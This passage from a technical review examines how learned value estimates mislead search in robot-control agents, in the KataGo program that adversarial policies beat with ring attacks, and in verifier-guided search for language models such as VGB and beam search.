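| Lowest of a random pair from the ten | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |

In another test, the researchers kept the lowest estimate in training but used the average of the ten in the search. This lowered the score by 0.19 for humanoids with hands. On Gym, the paper's summary reports a drop of 0.33, but the drop calculated from its task-by-task scores is 0.72. Either way, using the lowest estimate only in training did not stop the search from exploiting high estimates.

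The remedy of taking the lowest of ten also raised TD-MPC2's score from 0.22 to 0.33 for humanoids with hands and from 0.78 to 0.81 on DeepMind Control.

### Pulling the policy towards the search

Other methods reduce the mismatch by changing the policy. *TD-M(PC)²* stores the distribution from which the search drew each action and penalises the policy for favouring actions that were unlikely under that distribution. The targets then use actions closer to those in the data. In the paper's own tests, this more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score for humanoids with hands. Chang and colleagues found that it raised the score from 0.22 to 0.44 for humanoids with hands but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.51 for those without.

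One drawback is that the stored choices come from earlier, weaker versions of the search. Chang and colleagues found that the search's choices changed much more during training than the policy's did, so they are an unstable target. A method called BMPC repeats the search on old states to give the policy up-to-date choices to imitate. But the robot never carries out these new choices, so the value function must again estimate the value of untested actions. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, BMPC scored 0.86 on DeepMind Control, better than MRS.Q, but only 0.38 for humanoids with hands.

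In *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) modified BMPC to penalise plans with uncertain estimates when it refreshes the policy's targets. The penalty helped on tasks that can end early, but not on the DeepMind Control tasks or humanoid crawling, which cannot end early. This fits the pattern in MRS.Q's results. A likely reason is that when a fall ends the episode, one overestimated movement can make the robot lose all its later reward.

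They also extended the horizon to six steps, using four learned models and averaging the estimates made after each step from one to six. If a plan is estimated to be worth 10 at each of the first five depths but 22 at the sixth because the final state is overvalued, its average is only 12. With these combined changes, the agent reached BMPC's final overall performance in 57% fewer steps.

Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, made three changes to *TD-M(PC)²*. One subtracts a penalty from the value at the end of each sequence when the ensemble's estimates disagree. The penalty is at most half a standard deviation, which is much milder than taking the lowest of ten estimates. The new agent did better than the original on eight of 13 humanoid tasks and worse on five. Removing the penalty lowered its score from 466 to 296 on a hurdles task and from 387 to 206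 on a difficult balancing task. Each score is an average of only three training runs, and the full agent's results varied widely between them.

They also tried both agents on a real robot arm that had to fit a wrench over a nut, after training only in simulation. With the nut size used in training, the new agent succeeded in 23 of 31 attempts and the original in 19. With two unfamiliar sizes, the new agent succeeded in 17 of 30 and the original in 14. These differences are small enough to be chance. Both agents did much worse on the smallest nut, where the new agent succeeded in 5 of 15 attempts and the original in 3.

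### Training on branches not taken

A program with a simulator can also collect data about actions that its demonstrations left out. Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, tested this on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Pandya started with 206 demonstrations. From every fourth recorded state, Pandya altered the next eight actions at random and ran the simulator to see what would have happened. This produced 6,013 branches totaling 48,104 steps. Pandya used the branches to teach the model the consequences of actions, but not as examples for the policy to imitate.

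The search samples 256 sequences of 12 actions around a starting plan and executes the first action of the best one. The program uses a model to predict where the block will be, then scores that position with a fixed formula based on distance to the target, not a learned value function. Any error in a score therefore comes from the model.

Pandya trained the agents 15 times with and without the branches, matching their initial weights and number of updates, and tested each on 200 starting positions. The main measure was the largest share of the target that the block covered during an episode:

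| Way of acting | Demonstrations only | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Search around the policy's current plan | 43.8% | 78.4% |
| Search around the previous plan | 21.3% | 51.1% |
| Learned policy, no search | 72.1% | 71.4% |

The extra data nearly doubled the coverage of the better search, but a separate policy trained only to imitate the demonstrations reached 78.3% coverage. The search completed the task, covering more than 95% of the target, in 32.8% of episodes, compared with 23.3% for the imitation policy. It had no such advantage over a better-tuned imitation policy, and a stronger imitation method completed the task more often than the search. The search also observed the block after every action, while the imitation policy executed four actions between observations.

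The branches barely changed prediction error for actions from held-out demonstrations, but for random actions they reduced the error in the block's predicted position after ten steps from 14.8 pixels to 7.1. A test on familiar actions alone would have missed this improvement. This is also a reason to be cautious about the similar model errors of MR.Q and TD-MPC2.

Even after this training, the search overestimated how much progress its chosen plans would make, predicting 10.9 pixels on average when the actual average was 1.2. To find the source of the problem, Pandya replaced the predicted scores for the policy's plans with exact ones from the simulator, and coverage rose by 12.2 percentage points. Using the simulator to help generate plans, but not to score them, brought no detectable gain.

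In a separate door-opening task, adding noisy demonstrations raised the search's success rate from 78.6% to 88.2%, but imitation alone succeeded 98.6% of the time. The branching method needs a simulator that can restart from any recorded state, so a physical robot can't collect data this way.

### Building a tree for a robot arm

Tree search is possible in robotics if the program first reduces continuous movement to a limited set of choices. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) does this with a library of 2,000 short movement sequences from successful attempts. Octo, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into such sequences, determines which ones the search considers at each node, and an exact simulator computes the result of each.

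An earlier version of this search, VLAPS, had no value function and relied on Octo's preferences and visit counts. V-VLAPS adds a small network that estimates the value of each resulting state, trained on attempts Octo made without search. The training target is 0.99^T for a state from which Octo succeeded T decisions later, and 0 for every state in a failed attempt.

The researchers tested 100 episodes in each of five groups of simulated tasks. Octo alone succeeded in 60.2% of episodes. With ten minutes of search per episode, both versions of the search, VLAPS and V-VLAPS, succeeded in 87.4%. With 30 minutes, V-VLAPS reached 91.6% and VLAPS 88.4%. If the episodes are independent, that gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

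With the shorter search, V-VLAPS failed 15 times on three difficult tasks, and 13 of those times it used up its ten minutes before moving. The estimated values of the first moves were all between −0.01 and 0.02, so they gave the search almost no basis for choosing among them.

Ren and colleagues explain that these states were still far from success. Distance is probably not the whole reason, since a state 100 decisions from success would still have a target of 0.37. The network learned to predict how well Octo does by itself, and Octo failed in 63% of episodes in this group of tasks. A state from which Octo usually fails gets a value near zero even if a search could succeed from there. Ren and colleagues propose training the network on attempts guided by V-VLAPS instead.

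## KataGo and the positions its training never covered

V-VLAPS's value network gave poor estimates in states from which its training attempts had usually failed. Far more training does not necessarily fix poor coverage. The Go program KataGo learned from about 57 million games against itself and plays much better than any human. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beats KataGo almost every time by steering the game into positions that KataGo's own games rarely contained.

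### Groups, liberties and rings

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes all its stones from the board. A player can save a surrounded group by breaking out, capturing some of the stones around it, or enclosing enough empty space.

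A group can connect to itself in a ring, usually with some enemy stones inside. If the enemy also surrounds the ring from outside, the ring's owner has to capture the inner stones or break out before the group runs out of liberties. People who have played for a few months can often see this danger, but KataGo regularly misjudges it.

### Training an opponent against a fixed program

KataGo works much like AlphaZero, with one network guiding a PUCT search. Wang and colleagues froze one version of KataGo and trained a second program, the *adversary*, on games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves. At positions in its search where KataGo was to move, it sampled a move from KataGo's policy, so it planned against KataGo's likely replies instead of the best possible ones. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

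An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program and learned little. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and finally against KataGo with more and more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked such passes and trained a second adversary, which found the ring attack after about a million games, with 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

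In a typical game, the adversary builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, forming a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring while KataGo takes most of the rest of the board. In one analysed game, the adversary began surrounding the ring at move 74, and KataGo could have saved it with a simple move at any time until move 189.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It loses to amateurs, and on a public Go server it ranked at about novice level.

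### Why self-play left the error in place

One of KataGo's developers explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 post about later attempts to defend the program, that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. Rings differ in size, number of liberties and what they enclose, so the number of cases is vast. What the network learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over well enough to make up for the missing examples.

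Self-play also gives the program little reason to explore these cases. Both sides use the same network, so when one side forms a weak ring, the other also rates it as safe, and attacking it looks like a waste of moves. The error can therefore persist, like the robot's low estimate for cell L, though here the estimate is too high.

The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and didn't change the winner or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone along a group. In a ring, the information could go round more than once, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly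 and rate the group as very safe.

### Win rates at larger search budgets

KataGo's search budget is the number of visits per move, where each visit is roughly one simulation. The adversary used 600 visits in all of these games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

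The researchers estimate that KataGo without search is about as strong as a weak professional, and that it is already superhuman at a little over 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search clearly helped, although the five-game difference between the last two rows could be chance. The largest searches also ran on up to 1,024 parallel threads, which makes each visit somewhat less effective.

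The attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without a computer's help. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, with the same number of visits.

### How the search inherits the error

A search looks at many future positions, but the same network evaluates all of them. While the ring is still on the board at the leaves, the network rates nearly every leaf as a win for KataGo, whether or not KataGo has defended, so the search doesn't favor the move that would save the ring. Averaging the evaluations doesn't cancel the errors, because they all overestimate KataGo's chances.

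The estimates become reliable once a simulation reaches the capture of the ring. To get there, the search has to explore the adversary's attacking moves, which PUCT may delay if the policy gives them low priors. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture, when the ring could no longer be saved.

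More search therefore helps only if it reaches the capture while KataGo can still prevent it. To measure how far ahead that is, the researchers examined 25 games KataGo lost at a low search budget and 25 it lost at ten million visits. They counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves at the low budget and 8.4 at ten million visits. If each position offered five plausible moves, looking six moves ahead would mean checking about 15,600 sequences, and looking eight ahead would mean checking about 390,000.

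The adversary in the second set had trained against larger searches and had probably learned to set longer traps. Larger searches also escape more of the short traps, which would raise the average trap length among lost games, but the researchers think this effect was small because the adversary still won most of the time.

They also took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing move with 1,600 visits, and ran the search again with larger budgets:

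| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

How much search KataGo needs depends on more than how far away the capture is. In another position, only three moves separated the last chance to prevent the capture from the capture itself, but KataGo still chose a losing move with a million visits and found the right one only with 2.5 million. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and it chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits.

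These results are consistent with the guarantee that a search eventually tries every move. But no practical search budget is known to be large enough, because the opponent influences how deep the search has to go. An adversary that trains against a larger budget can learn to set up a capture that lies more moves ahead.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to correct the evaluator instead of searching more. They judged each defence by replaying the old attack and by training new adversaries against the defended program.

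The first defence was already part of KataGo's official training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from ring positions Wu had picked by hand, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used even a small search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

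A new ring attack won 65% of games against a later version of KataGo, the network from December 2023. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training data, and the attack's win rate fell to 3% against the network from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games.

The second defence automated this contest. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. During its training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. Each version of KataGo, given 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained with. But the final adversary, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

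This defence did make search more useful against some attacks. Two other adversaries, which had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so it might have learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, despite having trained only against KataGo. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

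The transformer made the same kind of mistake even on an 11-by-11 board. In one position that Black was winning, it gave White an average winning chance of 80% with 512 visits. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered that estimate to 1.7%. With the ring intact but 2,048 visits, the estimate was 6.5%, so a moderate increase in search was enough to correct the mistake in this position.

The table shows the adversaries' win rates for each defence, with KataGo's visits per move in brackets:

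| Defence | Known ring attack before | Known ring attack after | New ring attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions, to May 2023 | 97% (4,096) | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Training on known positions, to May 2024 | 65% (4,096) | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 97% (4,096) | under 5% (256) | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Transformer network | 97% (4,096), ordinary KataGo | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

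Both types of network are vulnerable, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the common cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

### An attack without a ring

One of the new adversaries found a different weakness. It was trained with 6% of the computing power used for KataGo's December 2023 network, and it won 91% of games against that network at 512 visits. It sets up positions in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to capture one stone in return, but the *superko* rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had looked dead, which decides the game.

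According to the KataGo developer's comment on *Beyond the Board*, similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games, where the stones are played in a different order and the superko rule makes no difference. When the developer switched superko rules in the attack positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though which rule applied decided the outcome. The shape was therefore familiar, but the network had not learned the rare case in which it is dangerous. A novelty measure based on the arrangement of stones might well miss these positions.

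Search corrects this error more easily than the ring error because its consequences are only two or three moves away. The adversary's win rate dropped sharply once KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. After KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### When an opponent chooses the positions

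KataGo's average accuracy in self-play is a poor guide to its accuracy against an opponent who looks for its mistakes. Suppose one in 10,000 self-play positions contains a dangerous ring, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning is off by 0.9 in those positions and exact in all others. Its average error in self-play is then 0.00009. If an adversary can create such rings in a quarter of the positions in its games, the average error in those games is 0.225, which is 2,500 times as large for the same network. The concentrability coefficient in the first section measures this kind of mismatch in how often positions occur, and an opponent can deliberately make it large.

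Such rings probably seldom arise unless someone builds them on purpose. Many players and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited the weakness. For someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games, accuracy on ordinary positions probably matters most. The weakness matters more when the program plays strangers, who may build rings deliberately. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on a public Go server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several other top programs.

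A second reply is that the defences increased the computing needed for an attack. Against the undefended KataGo, 1,206 days of computing on one V100 graphics card were enough to train an adversary from scratch to a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits. Against the May 2023 network, another 1,155 days of training raised an already successful adversary's win rate only to 47%. But that adversary then needed just 293 more days to reach 75% against the May 2024 network, which had received several times as much training on ring positions. The defences therefore seem to have added much less computing for an attacker who already has a working attack.

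Defending against any one known attack takes little computing compared with training attackers. In the nine-round contest, training the defender took 282 days of computing and training the attackers took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, and that the main obstacle is finding varied attacks with less computing.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network, which lowered the original attack's average success rate from 70% to 24%. The paper leaves other adversaries to future work, and its results for a pure transformer show how much a new adversary can matter.

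KataGo is still a standard tool for judging positions, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses it this way. In May 2024 the KataGo project began releasing larger, stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not test these, so their results don't show how well the newer networks would resist an adversary trained against them.

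## Language models searching with learned step verifiers

KataGo's evaluator fails mainly when an opponent sets up rare positions. A language model can reach unfamiliar states without an opponent, because each token it writes becomes part of its input, so an odd early choice affects everything after it. Many systems therefore add a *verifier*, a second model that scores unfinished answers so that a search can drop the bad ones.

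### Partial answers as nodes of a tree

The root of the tree is the question, and every other node is a partial answer. An action adds one token, or a longer step such as a line of a proof. The language model is the policy, and the verifier is the value function. The Levin search over reasoning steps also used a language model as the policy, but it had no value function and limited the number of model queries.

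Developers train two kinds of verifier. An *outcome-supervised value model* estimates the probability that the language model will reach a correct final answer from the current partial answer. A *process reward model* scores the latest step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines a step's score as the probability that the step is correct given that all earlier steps are, so the product of the scores estimates the probability that the whole solution is correct. If ten steps each score 0.95, that estimate is about 0.60.

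The simplest way to use a verifier is *best-of-N*: the model writes N complete answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. *Beam search* uses the verifier along the way and, like the pruning search in the first section, keeps only the few best-scoring partial answers at each step. *Step-by-step resampling* picks the next step at random instead, with probability proportional to

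$$\pi(a \mid y)\;\hat V(y, a)$$

where y is the answer so far, π is the language model's probability for the step a, and V̂ is the verifier's value for the answer with that step added. If the model gives two steps probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the verifier gives them values of 0.1 and 0.6, the weights are 0.08 and 0.12. The program then picks the second step 60% of the time, whereas a beam search that keeps one path would always pick it.

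None of these methods has A\*'s guarantee of finding a best solution. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that such a guarantee depends on admissible estimates, and that searches with language models use learned values only as a rough guide.

### What a perfect verifier saves

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how many language model calls a search needs with and without a step verifier. Suppose a model writes D random zeros and ones, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Writing whole strings until one is right takes D × 2^D calls on average, or about 21 million for D = 20. If a verifier can tell after each token whether an acceptable ending is still possible, the program can redraw each wrong token immediately, which takes 2D calls on average, or 40 for D = 20.

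A better algorithm can't always make up for the lack of a step verifier. In one constructed family of language models, each model has a secret string of D − 1 tokens and can produce an acceptable last token only after that exact string. Trying any other string rules out only that string. Without a step verifier, the expected number of calls therefore grows exponentially with D, whatever the algorithm.

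These results assume a verifier that never makes a mistake. Botta and colleagues point out that a real verifier probably gets less accurate as partial answers get more unusual.

### How a 10% error grows with length

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues show how much damage a slightly wrong verifier can do. In their example, a language model picks each token at random from a, b and c, and an answer is correct if it contains no c. The aim is to sample correct answers in the same proportions as the model generates them, so a and b should each appear half the time.

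If the verifier is exact except that its value is 10% too high whenever the latest token is a, every estimate in the tree is within 10% of the truth. Step-by-step resampling never picks c, because its value is zero, and it picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, instead of 0.5. This adds about 2.4 a's over 100 tokens, which is less than the standard deviation of about 5, but about 238 over 10,000 tokens, where the standard deviation is about 50.

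*Total variation distance* measures the shift by the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is about 0.19 for 100 tokens and 0.98 for 10,000. With 10,000 tokens, an unbiased sampler would produce more than 5,119 a's about 1% of the time, while this one does so about 99% of the time. The expected excess of a's grows in proportion to the length, but the random variation grows only as its square root, so even a tiny constant bias eventually produces an excess larger than the random variation.

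All of these answers are still correct, so the error reduces variety but not accuracy. In the researchers' other example, it also lowers reward. Tokens are 0 or 1, the reward is the share of ones, and the target distribution picks 1 about 73% of the time. The verifier's values are right but arrive one token late, so both choices for the next token get the same value and resampling picks 1 only half the time. The late value shows whether the previous token was good, but a program that only moves forwards can't go back and change it.

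### VGB, a search that can delete tokens

The researchers' algorithm, VGB, can go back. It takes a random walk on the tree of partial answers:

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Give each possible next token a weight equal to its probability under the language model times the verifier's value for the extended answer, as in step-by-step resampling. Give the option of deleting the latest token a weight equal to the verifier's value for the current answer.
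3. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise, choose one of the options at random in proportion to the weights.
4. After a fixed number of moves, return the answer if it is complete. If it isn't, start again.

Once an answer is complete, the search can only delete its last token. If the program can check final answers exactly, it scores complete answers with the true reward instead of the verifier's value.

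In the example with a, b and c, the walk uses the same inflated value as the weight for adding an a and for deleting it. With exact values, the forward weights add up to the weight for going back, so the walk moves forward and back equally often. With the 10% error, it goes back on about 51% of its moves from a partial answer ending in a, and on about 49% from one ending in b, which undoes the extra a's.

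The cancellation is exact for complete answers. In the long run, the walk crosses the link between a partial answer and its extension y equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to π(y)V̂(y), where π(y) is the language model's probability for the whole text of y. A complete answer has only one link, so the walk's share of time there is proportional to

$$\pi(y)\,r(y)$$

where r is the true final reward. This is exactly the target distribution, and the verifier's errors at earlier nodes do not appear in it.

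### What the two theorems promise

The verifier's errors still affect how long the walk takes to settle. VGB's first theorem assumes that final rewards are exact and that the verifier's value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth at *every* partial answer. To bring the distribution of complete answers within a total variation distance of δ from the target, VGB then needs on the order of

$$H^2\,(1+\varepsilon)^4\,\log(1/\delta)$$

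moves per run, where H is the length of the answer, apart from logarithmic factors. A 10% error multiplies the number of moves by about 1.5 at any length, so the error no longer builds up. Values that are off by a factor of two multiply it by 16. But the condition covers the whole tree, so a single partial answer that the verifier rates at a thousandth of its true value raises the factor to 10^12.

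Long answers also require a lot of computation. A run is guaranteed to end on a complete answer only with a probability of about 1 in 8H, so the total with restarts is on the order of H³ moves, though a modified version needs only H². For an answer of 10,000 tokens, H² is 100 million, while step-by-step resampling would make 10,000 moves. Treating the same answer as 50 steps of 200 tokens reduces H² to 2,500. But the program can't list every possible 200-token step, so it has to sample candidates, and the amount of computation then depends on how readily the language model proposes good ones.

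The second theorem no longer requires exact final rewards, and it requires value estimates to be accurate only on average. At each length, the average ratio of estimated to true value must be at most 1 + ε, and so must the average ratio of true to estimated value. Both averages are over answers drawn from the *target* distribution, the good answers the search is trying to produce.

What the theorem promises in return is much weaker. Apart from a fraction δ of the target's probability, VGB gives every answer at least

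$$\frac{\delta}{48\,H\,(1+\varepsilon)^2}$$

of the probability that the target gives it. For 100 tokens, with ε and δ both 0.1, that is about 1/58,000. The number of moves is on the order of H⁵/δ⁴, or 10^14 here, although the researchers did not try to make it small. The promise is still useful when someone can check final answers, because drawing many answers and keeping the best one then works with a number of draws that grows in proportion to the length, not exponentially.

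### Accurate on the wrong answers

A verifier normally learns from answers the language model wrote by itself, so it becomes accurate on average over those answers. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that average accuracy is not enough. Suppose a model writes 40 random bits. An answer earns a tiny reward if its first 20 bits are all 0, a large reward if its last 20 bits also match a secret string, and nothing otherwise. With suitable rewards, about half of the target distribution's probability is on the single answer that earns the large reward.

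The verifier in this example is exact for the first 20 bits but gives no information about the secret. The model writes 20 zeros by chance about once in a million attempts, so the verifier's average error over the model's own answers is around one in a million. But a search that uses the verifier goes straight to the 20 zeros. It then has to guess one string out of about a million, and no algorithm can do better with the same verifier unless it can also check final answers.

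An opponent created this kind of mismatch between training and use for KataGo, but here the search itself creates it by using the verifier as intended, to move the model away from its usual answers.

A small absolute error can be just as misleading. If only one 40-bit string is correct, the true value of any partial answer up to 20 bits long is at most about one in a million. A verifier that assigns zero to every such partial answer is off by at most that much, but it doesn't help choose the first 20 bits.

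### Bracket strings and Python tests

The researchers tested VGB on strings of round and square brackets that have to close in the right order. They trained a small language model on strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square, and then gave it an unfamiliar opening of 16 round brackets. The verifier learned from 10,000 of the model's own completions. Each method then wrote 3,000 completions, without access to the true rewards:

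| Method | Correct | Different correct answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Step-by-step resampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 at every token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 for every 8 tokens | 89.9% | 70 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Always taking the best-scoring token was the most accurate method but repeated the same few answers. VGB was nearly as accurate and produced more than seven times as many different answers, but took 23 times as many steps as resampling. The version with momentum, which changes direction less often, removed most of the extra steps, but in another test it matched the target distribution no better than plain resampling.

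That test used 12 unfamiliar openings and the true rewards for complete answers. VGB came closer to the target distribution than resampling on all 12. Letting the language model write whole answers until one is correct gives exactly the right distribution without a verifier. VGB needed fewer steps than this method on ten of the openings but more on two of the easier ones, so a verifier is worth using only when the model rarely succeeds alone.

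Backtracking helped most when the verifier could detect a mistake only after it was made. In one artificial task, each block of a string contained a choice that the verifier couldn't judge until the next token. Resampling gets such a choice right half the time, so it would complete ten blocks about once in 1,000 attempts. Once the verifier had learned to recognise mistakes afterwards, VGB, which backtracks, found correct answers in less computing time, and its advantage grew with the length of the string.

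The results on code were less clear. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, wrote Python test cases using VGB and using resampling. VGB matched the natural spread of lengths better, but the two methods did not clearly differ in the types of object used or the number of different tests. VGB's advantage in accuracy disappeared when the verifier used the language model's internal state at only the latest token, instead of an average over all the tokens so far.

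Botta and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler kind of backtracking. When the verifier rejects a partial answer, their program deletes a fixed number of tokens, rewrites them with the model's most probable choices and continues. It can backtrack up to a set number of times. On bracket strings where the model had previously gone wrong, four backtracks of six tokens each raised accuracy from 33% to 92%. Going back just one token barely helped, probably because the tokens before the mistake had already led the model into an unfamiliar context. On 10,000 new, unfamiliar openings, backtracking reduced the number of errors from 462 to 200. When the model was already avoiding its least likely tokens, backtracking reduced errors from 240 to 179.

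In another experiment, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote test cases. With backtracking, 71.4% of the requested tests were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for ordinary sampling and 68.4% for choosing the better of two candidates for each block of text, though the margins of error overlap. Backtracking with a flawless verifier reached only 71.9%, so the language model was the main limit in this task. Deleting ten tokens at a time instead of four lowered the score to 62.2%, perhaps because each rewrite gave the model another chance to make a mistake.

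### Beam search and the paths it throws away

Unlike VGB, beam search can't return to a path it has dropped, so it can do badly even when every value is exact. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example, which we can work out for answers of 20 bits. If the first bit is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If the first bit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average reward after starting with 0 is 1/1,024, so the verifier correctly gives that start the lower value. A beam search with up to 512 paths drops every answer that starts with 0 and ends up with a reward of 1/512. Step-by-step resampling starts with 0 a third of the time, and the verifier's values then lead it to the full reward of 1.

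These values describe how well the language model would do on average if it continued alone, not the best result a search could reach. V-VLAPS's value network had the same limitation because it had learned from a robot policy acting without search.

Learned verifiers add their own errors. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes many independent solutions. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems with five levels of difficulty). A method solved a problem if at least one of its final solutions was correct.

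With one solution per problem, beam search did better than repeated sampling. Its lead on GSM8K with a process reward model was more than 20 percentage points, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook beam search with a value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows beam search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. For the "unfamiliar" columns, the researchers left all problems of that level out of training.

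| Verifier | Solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Unfamiliar level 4 | Unfamiliar level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

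With 32 solutions, search did worst on hard problems, where it should be most useful. Leaving a level out of training clearly increased the deficit for the value model but only slightly increased it for the process reward model, whose training data had missing and unreliable labels.

The comparison favours beam search because beam search generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept. It also favours repeated sampling, because counting any correct solution assumes that someone can recognise it. That assumption is realistic for computer-checked proofs or code with tests. For other problems, a program also has to choose one of the 32 solutions, perhaps with the same flawed verifier.

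To find out why search fell behind, Yu and colleagues examined the problems it failed to solve when it kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They completed each partial solution up to 16 times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had found valid partial solutions at some step but discarded all of them.

In a beam search, all the paths depend on the same verifier. If it scores one plausible mistake too highly, versions of that mistake can fill all eight places. The search has to avoid this at every step, so even a 95% chance of keeping a valid path at each step gives only about a 60% chance of still having one after ten steps. Repeated sampling can't fail in this way because the attempts are independent. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, 32 attempts include a correct one about 81% of the time.

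Generating more candidates while keeping the same number of paths did not help and sometimes lowered the score. More problems had a valid path available, but there were also more wrong steps that the verifier might mistakenly rate very highly. Taking the maximum caused the same bias in the Atari search.

The search kept a valid path more often when it chose paths at random, favoring those with higher scores. The gain was about 2 percentage points on GSM8K and up to 11.8 on unfamiliar level 4 problems. Relying less on the scores generally helped on the harder problems. Completing each partial solution once and scoring the result also helped. Yu and colleagues measured these gains at individual selection steps, which doesn't show how many more problems either change would solve.

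### Beam search without a step verifier

A program can also rank partial answers by the language model's own probabilities and use a reward model only to choose among the finished ones. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this method for programs that can draw samples from a model but can't read its exact probabilities. They constructed cases in which the correct token always has a probability of 1/C, and beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time if it draws C²/16 samples or fewer for each partial answer. With C = 100, that threshold is 625 samples.

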